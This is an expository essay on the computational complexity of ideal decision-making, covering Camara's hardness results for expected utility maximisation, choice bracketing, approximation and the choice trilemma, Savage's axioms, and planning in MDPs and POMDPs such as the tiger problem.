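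Gao's result refutes the idea that high treewidth is unusual, at least in networks that nobody designed. It doesn't show that inference on those networks is hard, because high treewidth rules out only the methods that depend on low treewidth, and the probability tables in a typical network may be far from the worst case. The objection is therefore reasonable for somebody with a particular network to run. It is much weaker as a defence of Bayesian updating as an ideal property, because the ideal requires the agent to update correctly in every case. A program that updates correctly only when the evidence is clear will go wrong when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when an agent can least rely on a guess.

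## Making many choices at once by expected utility

An agent that knows every probability still has to find its best option. When an action consists of many decisions, this search can be infeasible even if a program can compute the expected utility of any single combination almost instantly. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) gives the example of an insurer that accepts or rejects contracts from $n$ clients and whose utility is the logarithm of its total wealth.

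Suppose the insurer has a wealth of 2.1, and a fair coin settles the only uncertain event. Contract A brings in 3 if the coin lands heads and costs 2 if it lands tails. Contract B does the reverse. Rejecting both gives a utility of ln 2.1, about 0.74. Accepting only A gives

$$\tfrac12 \ln 5.1 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.34,$$

and accepting only B gives the same. But accepting both guarantees a profit of 1, and ln 3.1 is about 1.13. An insurer that judged each contract on its own would turn down a certain gain.

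With $n$ contracts there are $2^n$ portfolios. If every contract were a copy of A or B, the insurer could pair them off. But real contracts depend on many different events, and a contract that is bad in one portfolio may be good in another.

### Utility functions that don't split into parts

The general model in Camara's 2021 paper represents an outcome as a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the income from each of $n$ assets. The agent faces $n$ separate menus, which Camara calls a product menu, and picks one lottery from each in any combination, without a budget constraint. All the lotteries depend on the same underlying state, so their payoffs can move together or in opposite directions, as those of A and B do. The description of the product menu divides the states into intervals and lists what each lottery pays in each interval. A Turing machine reads this description and prints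 its choices in polynomial time.

The utility function is the same for every menu, so a programmer can tailor a program to it. This makes a hardness result more informative than the earlier reduction from 3-SAT, which encoded the formula in the utility function. If payoffs were certain, an agent could easily maximise any increasing utility function by taking the highest payoff on each menu. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from risk, even though the menu states every probability.

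Theorem 1 of the paper concerns symmetric utility functions, for which swapping the payoffs of two decisions makes no difference. This is a natural assumption when the payoffs are money. Camara proves that there are only two cases. The function may be additively separable, meaning that

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n),$$

in which case maximising expected utility on product menus is tractable, as long as $f$ itself is easy to compute. In every other case it is NP-hard. The theorem needs no assumption stronger than P ≠ NP.

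One can tell which case applies by varying two payoffs and holding the rest fixed. A symmetric function is additively separable exactly when $u(a,a,\dots) + u(b,b,\dots) = 2u(a,b,\dots)$ for all values of $a$, $b$ and the other payoffs. The insurer's function fails this test with payoffs of 0 and 1, since ln 2.1 + ln 4.1 ≈ 2.15 but 2 ln 3.1 ≈ 2.26. Every function of total income fails unless it is linear. So if P ≠ NP, a risk-averse investor who cares only about total income has no tractable way to maximise expected utility on every menu.

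The proof is a reduction from MAX 2-SAT, the problem of making as many two-term clauses true as possible. MAX 2-SAT is NP-hard, although a program can quickly decide whether all the clauses can be true together. The reduction is simplest when only the largest payoff counts, as for somebody who can eat one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Each variable becomes a menu with two lotteries, "true" and "false", and each clause gets an equal share of the states. A lottery pays 1 in the states of every clause that its truth value satisfies, and 0 elsewhere. In any state, the agent has utility 1 if at least one chosen lottery satisfies that state's clause. The expected utility is therefore the share of clauses that are true, so the best combination of lotteries solves MAX 2-SAT.

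The construction needs adjusting for other utility functions. If utility is the square of total income, for example, a clause with two true terms would otherwise count for more than a clause with one. Camara therefore splits each clause's states into three parts, one for each way in which a two-term clause can be true, and sets the payoff at $\sqrt{2/3}$ in the first part and 1 in the others. A clause then yields an average utility of 14/9 if one or both of its terms are true, and 2/3 if neither is. A similar adjustment works for every symmetric function that fails the test. For functions like the logarithm, where unequal payoffs are worth more than equal ones, the construction gives false clauses the higher utility instead. Maximising expected utility then solves MIN 2-SAT, which is also NP-hard.

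### Choice bracketing

Narrow choice bracketing means making each decision as if it were the only one. With $n$ menus of $k$ lotteries each, the agent looks at $nk$ lotteries instead of $k^n$ combinations. This still maximises expected utility if utility is additively separable. Theorem 1 therefore implies that an agent with symmetric preferences behaves exactly like a narrow bracketer if it maximises expected utility by a tractable procedure.

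Many people do bracket narrowly. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25 per cent chance of \$1,000, and between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing \$1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73 per cent of participants, and only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair, which has the same odds and leaves the participant \$10 better off either way. Economists have also derived bracketing from assumptions about preferences alone. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026), for example, an agent whose decisions fall into separate brackets ignores any correlation between risks in different brackets.

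Utility functions without symmetry can also be tractable if the decisions divide into small groups, or brackets, that can be considered separately. For example, a shopper may consider cereal together with milk, and napkins separately. If each bracket contains at most about $\log n$ decisions, with a fixed number of options per decision, trying every combination within each bracket takes polynomial time.

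Camara also describes dynamic choice bracketing, in which the brackets change as the agent works through its decisions. For example, a person might be choosing a city to live in and how much to buy of each of 30 products. The value of snow boots depends on the city but not on how much gasoline the person buys. With five cities and four options per product, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. But the person can find the best purchases for each city one product at a time and then compare the cities, which takes 600 evaluations.

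A graph can represent such cases in general. It has a point for each decision, and two decisions are linked unless the utility function can be written as a sum of two parts, one that doesn't depend on the first decision and one that doesn't depend on the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all linked to one another, that can be obtained by deleting points or links and merging linked points. In the city example, every link is between the city and a product, so the number is two however many products there are. For a symmetric function that isn't additively separable, every decision is linked to every other, so the number is $n$. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if the number grows at most in proportion to $\log n$.

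Theorem 3 states that maximising expected utility is tractable on product menus for every Hadwiger separable function that is easy to compute. The proposed algorithm is variable elimination with maximisation in place of summation. When it eliminates a decision, it stores the best option as a function of the remaining decisions that affect it.

However, the theorem as stated appears to be false, for a reason Camara doesn't discuss. If the decisions lie on a square grid and utility is the sum of $x_i x_j$ over all neighbouring pairs, the Hadwiger number never exceeds four, because a grid can be drawn without crossing lines. Yet product menus for this utility function can encode MAX 2-SAT for formulas whose graph can also be drawn without crossing lines, and that restricted problem is still NP-hard. The algorithm fails because its tables, like those used for inference, grow exponentially with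 the treewidth, and a large grid has a high treewidth.

If the treewidth is at most proportional to $\log n$ and each menu has a fixed number of options, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Low treewidth therefore makes this kind of optimisation tractable, as it does inference. Camara's website lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so a later version may restate the theorem.

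### What remains of the converse

Theorem 2 is the converse of Theorem 3: if a tractable procedure maximises expected utility, its utility function must be Hadwiger separable. Its proof assumes the non-uniform ETH, a version of ETH for programs with precomputed advice. Because this assumption is stronger than ETH, the refutation of ETH also refutes it, and the proof no longer works.

Most of the argument still holds. Camara first proves a lemma that doesn't depend on ETH. If the Hadwiger number is $d$, a tractable procedure for maximising expected utility can solve MAX 2-SAT with $d$ variables in time polynomial in $n$, given suitable advice. The advice describes how to turn the graph into $d$ mutually linked points. Each point represents one variable and may consist of several merged decisions, so the menu includes large rewards for making those decisions agree.

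Suppose first that $d$ grows like a fixed power of $n$, such as $\sqrt{n}$. Time polynomial in $n$ is then also polynomial in $d$, so a tractable procedure would give a polynomial-time algorithm for MAX 2-SAT. No such algorithm exists if NP-hard problems remain hard for programs with precomputed advice, an assumption that the treewidth theorem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also uses.

If $d$ grows faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than any power of $n$, the lemma gives only a subexponential algorithm for MAX 2-SAT. ETH ruled out such algorithms, but they are now known to exist, so there is no contradiction. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) could close most of the gap, although Camara's papers don't make this inference. If $d$ grows like $(\log n)^2$, time polynomial in $n$ is only about $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, up to a constant in the exponent. A formula of length $L$ translates into a MAX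 2-SAT problem with roughly $L$ variables, so a tractable procedure would contradict SH, if SH also holds for programs with advice. The same reasoning applies when $d$ grows like $(\log n)^{1.01}$, but it doesn't settle the case of functions whose Hadwiger number grows only slightly faster than $\log n$, such as $\log n \log\log n$.

Theorem 1 is unaffected because it does not rely on ETH, and it already covers the insurer and anyone else who cares only about total wealth.

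### Approximation and the expected utility axioms

An agent whose objective is too hard to maximise can settle for a procedure that does reasonably well. Camara measures how well a procedure does by the share of the best possible expected utility that it guarantees on every menu, with the utility of zero payoffs set to zero. A procedure obeys the expected utility axioms if its choices exactly maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, which needn't be the agent's real objective. For example, a narrow bracketer obeys the axioms.

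Theorem 4 states that, for many objectives, no procedure can at once be tractable, guarantee a fixed positive share of the optimum and obey the axioms. Camara calls this the choice trilemma, because a procedure can have any two of these properties. The theorem relies on the same assumption about programs with precomputed advice. The 2021 proof cites Theorem 2, but the part of Theorem 2 that still holds is enough, and Camara's 2020 outline of the proof uses only that part.

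The proof constructs a menu on which bracketing performs very badly. Suppose the objective is the square root of total income. A tractable procedure that obeys the axioms must treat a large set of decisions, say 100, as separate from one another. In each, the agent chooses between a lottery that pays 1 with probability 2/102 and one that pays 1 with probability 1/102. The lotteries with the better odds all pay in the same states, while each of the others pays in a state where no other lottery pays.

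If the agent makes each decision separately, it chooses the better odds every time. It then receives 100 with probability 2/102 and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is $10 \times 2/102$, or about 0.20. Choosing the worse odds every time gives a payoff of 1 with probability 100/102, for an expected utility of 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, the second expected utility is about 50 times the first, and this ratio grows without limit as the number of decisions increases.

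A greedy algorithm avoids this problem. It goes through the decisions in order, each time picking the lottery that adds most to the expected value of the real objective, given the lotteries already picked and assuming that all later decisions pay nothing. In the example, it first picks the better odds. A second lottery that pays in the same states would add only $(\sqrt{2} - 1) \times 2/102$, which is less than 1/102, so it picks the worse odds the next 99 times. Its expected utility is 101/102, the highest possible on this menu.

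Camara proves that the greedy algorithm achieves at least half the optimum if the objective never falls when payoffs rise and has diminishing returns, meaning that a payoff adds less when the agent already has others. If we replace the choices in the best combination one by one with the greedy choices, each replacement lowers the objective by at most as much as the greedy algorithm gained at that step, because of diminishing returns. The total loss is therefore at most the value of the greedy combination, so the optimum is at most twice that value.

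The greedy algorithm can achieve as little as half the optimal expected utility. Suppose only the largest payoff counts. The first menu offers a prize on heads or a prize on tails, and the second offers only a prize on heads. Both prizes on the first menu have the same expected utility, so the algorithm may pick either. If it picks heads, its final expected utility is 1/2, but picking tails would have given 1.

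The 2020 paper applies this guarantee to the insurer, but only by assuming that the program measures utility relative to the worst possible outcome. The guarantee holds, for example, for an insurer with wealth 1 that chooses among contracts that never lose money and measures its utility as the gain over ln 1. It doesn't cover contracts A and B. The risk of loss makes each of them alone worse than nothing, so the greedy algorithm, which adds one contract at a time, rejects both. With three contracts of each kind, it rejects all six and gets a utility of 0.74, while accepting all six would give ln 5.1, about 1.63.

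Where the guarantee holds, the greedy algorithm still violates the continuity axiom, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Other approximation methods violate the axioms in other ways. When only the largest payoff counts, a program can solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractional choices, then use the fractions as probabilities for picking actual lotteries. This guarantees $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum on average, about 63 per cent, but it makes the choices random.

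Camara has a stronger argument for abandoning the axioms than the approximation ratio alone, which is a guarantee for the worst menu. An agent can run any tractable procedure that obeys the axioms alongside the greedy algorithm and keep whichever combination has the higher expected value. For these objectives, the combined procedure is still tractable, is at least as good as the original on every product menu, and is far better on some. An agent that insists on the axioms therefore does worse by its own standard.

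As with inference, one can also object that hard cases may be rare. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop it after a minute and, if it had not finished, choose something acceptable. But that agent would not be an expected utility maximiser, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time.

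### Why consumer data look different

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2011. They studied records of what a consumer bought at various prices and budgets. As Camara summarises their result, if any utility function can explain a finite set of such purchases, then so can one that is easy to maximise. In their setting, requiring tractability therefore rules out no purchases that utility maximisation allows.

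For goods that can be bought in any quantity, the result follows from a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If $T$ purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function that always increases with the amount of each good, they are consistent with maximising one whose value is the smallest of $T$ linear functions. A program can find the best affordable bundle for such a function by linear programming, which takes polynomial time.

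The two results differ partly because they cover different amounts of behaviour. A finite record doesn't show what the consumer would do at other prices, so an observer can pick whichever preferences fit the record and are easiest to compute. Camara requires the program to choose from every product menu and from every pair of lotteries. These choices determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

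When outcomes are certain, a consumer can often switch to an easier utility function, because only the ranking of bundles matters. For example, $x_1 x_2$ and $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ rank bundles identically when both quantities are positive, and the second function is additively separable. An investor facing risk cannot make this switch, because the two functions lead to different choices over lotteries.

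So the consumer result mainly concerns whether an outside observer can detect computational limits in a set of purchases. Someone writing a decision procedure for a given objective can't replace that objective with an easier one that fits past choices. Even in the consumer setting, maximising a given utility function can be hard. Camara cites work by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler in which the consumer's problem is NP-hard because the utility function is part of the input.

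### Choosing a subset of items

Optimisation can also be hard without risk if the value of one item depends on which others the agent takes. *Sources of complexity in subset choice* (van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec, 2005) illustrates this with pizza toppings. A diner values salami at 9, ham at 7 and pineapple at 2. Combining salami and ham subtracts 3 because they taste alike, and combining ham and pineapple adds 5. The three toppings together are therefore worth 20, the highest total among the 32 subsets of the five toppings on offer.

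If the values added up, the diner could take every topping with a positive value. If the value of each subset were unrelated to the others, the only sure method would be to check all of them, more than a million for 20 toppings. The pairwise model lies between these extremes, but finding the best subset is still NP-hard. If every topping is worth 1 and each clashing pair subtracts 1, the highest total is the size of the largest set with no clashes, and finding such a set is a standard NP-hard problem.

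A parameter other than the number of items may explain why a particular problem is easy. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter $k$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. Suppose that rejecting $k$ items would remove every clash. At least one item in each clashing pair must be rejected, so a program can pick a pair, try rejecting each item in a separate branch, and repeat until each branch has no clashes left or has rejected $k$ items. There are at most $2^k$ branches, so if the work in each is proportional to $n$, the total time is at most proportional to $2^k n$.

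To compare running times, van Rooij and colleagues assume that a person performs ten basic mental operations a second. With 50 items and $k = 8$, $2^k n$ operations take 21 minutes, $n^k$ operations take 120,000 years, and trying all $2^n$ subsets takes 3.5 million years. Performing a thousand operations in parallel helps little. For an algorithm that needs $2^n$ steps, it raises the largest number of items a person can handle in five minutes from 11 to 21.

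If $k$ is instead the number of items to accept, finding $k$ items with no clashes is equivalent to finding $k$ mutual friends in a network, where compatible items count as friends. Under the assumption about mutual friends that some earlier results used in place of ETH, no algorithm solves this in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$. So an agent may find it easy to choose a few items to reject from a long list, but hard to choose a few compatible ones to accept.

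### Complexity and Savage's axioms

In the examples so far, the agent already has probabilities and utilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both from preferences. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that these axioms are implausible for both people and machines, because satisfying them is computationally intractable in most situations.

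They mainly object to completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank any two acts. They consider a shopper who chooses from 10 goods, which form 1,024 possible bundles, and claim that a full ranking could take 102,247,563 comparisons. This figure is wrong, because it counts the ways to rank 10 items when ties are allowed. A standard sorting method can rank all 1,024 bundles with around 9,000 comparisons. Completeness is still unrealistic for larger choices, since 40 goods form about a trillion bundles, too many for any shopper to rank.

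But an agent can have a ranking without storing it. It can use a formula for utility to compare any two options when it needs to, and the values of 40 goods are enough to rank a trillion bundles if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. Camara proves that if a tractable procedure obeys the expected utility axioms, a program that knows the best and worst outcomes can also compute the procedure's utility function efficiently. This amounts to an efficient version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem, the 1944 result that preferences over lotteries that satisfy certain axioms correspond to some utility function.

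The program offers the procedure a choice between an outcome $x$ and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The utility of $x$ is the value of $p$ at which the choice switches, and 100 such questions are enough to find it to within 0.01. However, the best option can be hard to find even when utility is easy to compute. For example, an agent can quickly compare any two portfolios by the logarithm of total wealth, but finding the best of $2^n$ portfolios is NP-hard. Completeness is therefore less of a problem than Bossaerts and colleagues suggest, and choosing the best option from a very large menu is the greater difficulty.

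Defenders of Savage often say that the theory only requires agents to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility, so the computations don't matter. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if an agent's choices always match the solution to an intractable problem, the agent has solved that problem, by whatever method. This answer is sound, and Camara makes the same point about people who aren't Turing machines. Bossaerts and colleagues add that the "as if" reading makes the theory less useful as advice. If beliefs are only a way of describing choices, nobody can tell the agent that its beliefs are misguided or that it could learn faster.

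They also argue that Bayes' rule keeps an agent's beliefs consistent but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns quickly. A shopper who is unsure which of a trillion bundles is best could try a thousand at random, update on the results, and still know almost nothing about the rest. The shopper already has all the relevant information and only needs to compute which bundle is best. A search that exploits the structure of the problem can do this much better than random sampling.

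None of this refutes the axioms as conditions on preferences. An agent with an additively separable utility function can satisfy them and choose efficiently from any product menu. The difficulty arises when the axioms are combined with a utility function that isn't additively separable. Many ordinary objectives, such as caution about total wealth, require one.

Complexity theory also helps to predict which decisions people find difficult. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that human performance and effort broadly follow the theory's measures of a particular problem's difficulty. People do not seem to recognise a hard problem in advance and set aside more effort for it, and early neural signals do not correlate with its difficulty.

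## Planning when the state is partly hidden

Most agents choose repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which they take the next one. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. The agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action.

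Suppose a machine earns 10 a day in good condition and 4 a day when worn. Each day it runs, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.2. A service takes a day, costs 5 and restores a worn machine. On the last day, the owner should run the machine whatever its condition. With two days left, running a worn machine earns 4 + 4 = 8, while servicing it first earns −5 + 10 = 5. With three days left, servicing it is better. The owner then has a good machine with two days left, which is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 18.8 on average, so servicing earns −5 + 18.8 = 13.8, compared with 12 for running the worn machine.

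The Bellman equation generalises this backward calculation. If $V_t(s)$ is the highest expected total reward with $t$ steps left, then

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

The discount factor $\beta$, which was 1 for the machine, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The equation replaces a search through all policies (rules for choosing actions) with one comparison for each state at each step. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each step takes about 10 million multiplications. If there is no final step and $\beta$ is below 1, a program can repeat the calculation until the values settle.

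Planning in an MDP is therefore tractable when the description lists every state. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is complete for P, so it is at least as hard as any other problem in P, and parallel processors probably wouldn't speed it up much.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so a program may have time to read a short description but not to visit every state. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows, without relying on any unproved assumption, that for some very succinct descriptions no polynomial-time algorithm finds the optimal policy.

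### The tiger problem

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a tiger behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the treasure's door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

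Opening a door at random is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. If the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, still worse than listening again. After two signals from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. Two signals that disagree cancel out. The best long-run plan is to listen until the tiger has sounded twice more on one side than on the other, which takes 2.7 attempts on average and leaves a profit of about 4 per round. If listening were right only 65 per cent of the time, the agent would have to wait for a lead of five.

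The agent's belief state is the probability it gives to each hidden state. After taking action $a$ and seeing signal $o$, it replaces the belief $b$ with

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s',a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, and it takes little computation when the states are few enough to list. When variables describe the state, each update is an inference problem like those in Bayesian networks. The current belief contains everything useful in the history, so the agent can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, whose current state it always knows. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, so the Bellman equation no longer reduces to a finite table.

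A program can instead compare complete plans. A five-step plan specifies a first action, a second action for each of the two signals that might follow, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices. With three actions to choose from each time, there are $3^{31}$ plans, about $6 \times 10^{14}$. For ten steps there are about $10^{488}$.

Many of these plans are never worth using. The value of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, so a program can keep only the plans that are best for at least one belief. Of the 27 two-step plans in the tiger problem, five remain. A three-step plan then needs only these five as continuations, which leaves 75 candidates instead of 2,187. But the number of remaining plans can still grow exponentially, and finding them can be hard even when there are few. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if a program could always find them in time polynomial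 in the number of plans kept before and after each step, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm. Their method, the witness algorithm, is fast only if there are also few useful plans for each possible first action.

### Plans with a deadline

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP with a fixed deadline is PSPACE-complete. The input is a POMDP with every state listed, a number of steps no larger than the number of states, and a target reward. The problem is to decide whether some policy's expected total reward is at least the target.

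A simpler construction shows that the problem is NP-hard. One clause of a logical formula is chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets the variables one at a time, gets no signals, and earns 1 if its settings make the hidden clause true. It can guarantee the reward only by making every clause true, so a planner that could tell whether the reward can be guaranteed could also decide satisfiability. The hidden state records only the clause, the current step and whether the clause is true yet. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 80,000 states, even though there are $2^{100}$ ways to set the variables.

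The proof of PSPACE-hardness uses visible coin tosses to set every second variable, so the agent must now have a good reply to every sequence of tosses, as in the board game that illustrated PSPACE. Membership in PSPACE is easier to prove, because a program can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and reuse the memory.

Even a rough answer is hard to compute. If the agent's settings make all but one of $m$ clauses true, it fails the first test with a probability of only $1/m$. But the test can run $5m$ times, with a fresh hidden clause each time and a reward only if every run succeeds. An unsatisfiable formula then gives the agent less than a 1 per cent chance of the reward. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites stronger constructions showing that approximating the best value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard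 when total reward lies between 0 and 1. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* covers several further variants, including guarantees of a fixed share of the optimum.

Even an agent that is given an optimal policy might be unable to store it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that some optimal policies have no polynomial-size description, unless PSPACE equals a class only slightly above NP. Restricting the search to small policies helps a little. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class that also contains the search for partial explanations in a Bayesian network.

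An even simpler policy reacts only to the latest signal. Golowich and colleagues point out that such policies can be arbitrarily bad and that finding the best one is still NP-hard. In the tiger problem, the best fixed rule of this kind is to listen forever, because one signal is never enough to justify opening a door.

### Plans without a deadline

If a plan can be arbitrarily long, some questions about it are undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The same holds for thresholds on discounted reward, undiscounted reward, average reward per step, and the probability of avoiding a bad state.

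The proof converts the question into whether an arbitrary program stops. Suppose the agent's signals carry no information, so its plan is just a list of actions, and let each action stand for a symbol. The plan is then a text, and the hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend on the current symbol. This system is called a probabilistic finite automaton. Madani and colleagues use one that very probably ends in a rewarding state if the text correctly records a given program running until it stops, and very probably doesn't otherwise. If the program never stops, no such record exists and every plan does badly.

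Checking the record involves comparing long counts, such as whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's. The automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't count that far. *the unbounded power of randomness* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, describes Rūsiņš Freivalds's randomized solution. The automaton tosses a coin for every letter, and a row scores a point when all its tosses come up heads. Rows of equal length score equally often. The automaton also compares the two counts modulo 1,000, which takes little memory, so unequal rows that pass this check differ by at least 1,000 letters. The shorter row is then at least $2^{1000}$ times as likely to score. If one row reaches 100 points before the other scores any, the lengths are almost certainly different.

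A row of 50 letters scores only once in about $2^{50}$ attempts, so the plan must contain an enormous number of copies of the same record. (The full proof must also stop errors in different copies from cancelling out.) The argument relies on plans having no length limit, so it does not work when there is a deadline.

The question about automata is undecidable even when the world is tiny. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, shows this for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary. Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* reduces this to seven states and five symbols. An agent could know exactly how such a world works and still have no general method for telling which starting beliefs give it a good chance of success.

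Discounting makes a large difference to how much this matters. If no single reward or penalty exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, everything after step $t$ can change the total by at most

$$\frac{\beta^t R_{\max}}{1-\beta}.$$

For the tiger problem with $\beta = 0.95$, a 238-step plan gets within 0.01 of the value of the best infinite plan. A program can therefore compute the optimal discounted value to any accuracy, along with an almost optimal policy. It can also determine whether the value is above or below a threshold by calculating until the error is small enough, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it never stops. For an agent that discounts and can tolerate a loss of 0.01, undecidability is not an obstacle, but running time can be. Going through all 238-step histories in the tiger problem would take about $10^{185}$ operations without the pruning described above.

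Without discounting, a decisive reward may come arbitrarily late, so no fixed planning horizon is sure to include it. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that even approximating the best plan's value is undecidable for undiscounted objectives. For example, no program can always distinguish problems in which some plan has at least a 0.99 probability of success from problems in which no plan has more than a 0.01 probability.

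### Worlds with informative signals

The hard finite problems work by keeping the agent in the dark, and Golowich and colleagues ask what happens if every signal is at least somewhat informative. Let $O$ be the table of signal probabilities for each state, so that $O^\top b$ is the distribution of signals an agent with belief $b$ expects. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, at every step and for all beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

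$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ substantially must lead to noticeably different predictions. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with $\gamma = 1/2$. The tiger problem would satisfy it with $\gamma = 0.7$ if the agent heard the tiger after every action and not only after listening. The condition places no restriction on how the state changes, which is useful because engineers can often add sensors but can't alter the laws of motion.

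Under this condition, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and another with 0.9. After four signals from the left, both are above 0.999. The algorithm therefore keeps only a window of recent actions and signals. It pretends that all states were equally likely when the window began, updates from there, and applies the Bellman equation to windows instead of whole histories. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $O$ possible signals and $H$ steps, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time

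$$H\,(OA)^{C \log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. For fixed $\gamma$ this is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only like a logarithm of the problem's size.

The proof guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$ per step. With two states, $\gamma = 0.7$ and a target error of 0.01, that requires a window of more than 20 trillion steps, whereas the tiger example needs about four. The theorem explains why short memories can work, but a programmer would have to choose the window length by experiment.

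Stable beliefs also help an agent judged by its average reward over unlimited time. If errors in the starting belief always fade, a policy that is optimal for the wrong starting belief is also optimal for the right one.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that polynomial time is not enough for observable POMDPs, but their proof assumed ETH, which has since been refuted. The proof also works with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) in place of ETH, although their paper doesn't mention this. Their reduction turns a formula with $n$ variables into a $\gamma$-observable POMDP of size $e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$, ignoring smaller factors. A polynomial-time planner would therefore decide satisfiability in time exponential in $\sqrt{n}$, which would contradict SH. By the same calculation, SH rules out time $K^{(\log K)^{0.99}}$ for problems of size $K$, so the exponent in the algorithm's running time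 is close to the best possible for constant $\gamma$.

Planning can be hard even when every pair of states produces clearly different signals, because two mixtures of states can still look identical. Golowich and colleagues use such mixtures to hide a satisfiability problem from the agent. They again state the lower bound under ETH, but the reduction takes polynomial time, so P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a planner that runs in time polynomial in the problem's size and in $1/\varepsilon$.

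*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds that may hide the state for a while but eventually reveal it. For example, a robot in a building of identical corridors might be lost until it passes the only red door. The problem is to decide whether the agent has a strategy that achieves a goal with probability 1, where the goal can concern an endless run, such as returning to the charger again and again. This is undecidable in general, but the paper gives algorithms for two classes of revealing POMDPs that track only which states are possible, not their probabilities. With $S$ states there are at most $2^S - 1$ non-empty sets of possible states, so the search is finite, though it may take exponential time. The method doesn't compute expected utility, so an agent choosing between a 90 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance still needs the probabilities.

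Other methods accept any POMDP and give a guarantee that depends on how the run goes. Point-based solvers, which date from the early 2000s, apply the Bellman equation only at a sample of beliefs. For each sampled belief they store the value of the best plan they have found and the slope of that value, which shows how good the plan is at nearby beliefs. If every belief the agent could reach lies within a distance $d$ of the sample, the error in the value is at most

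$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, d}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards.

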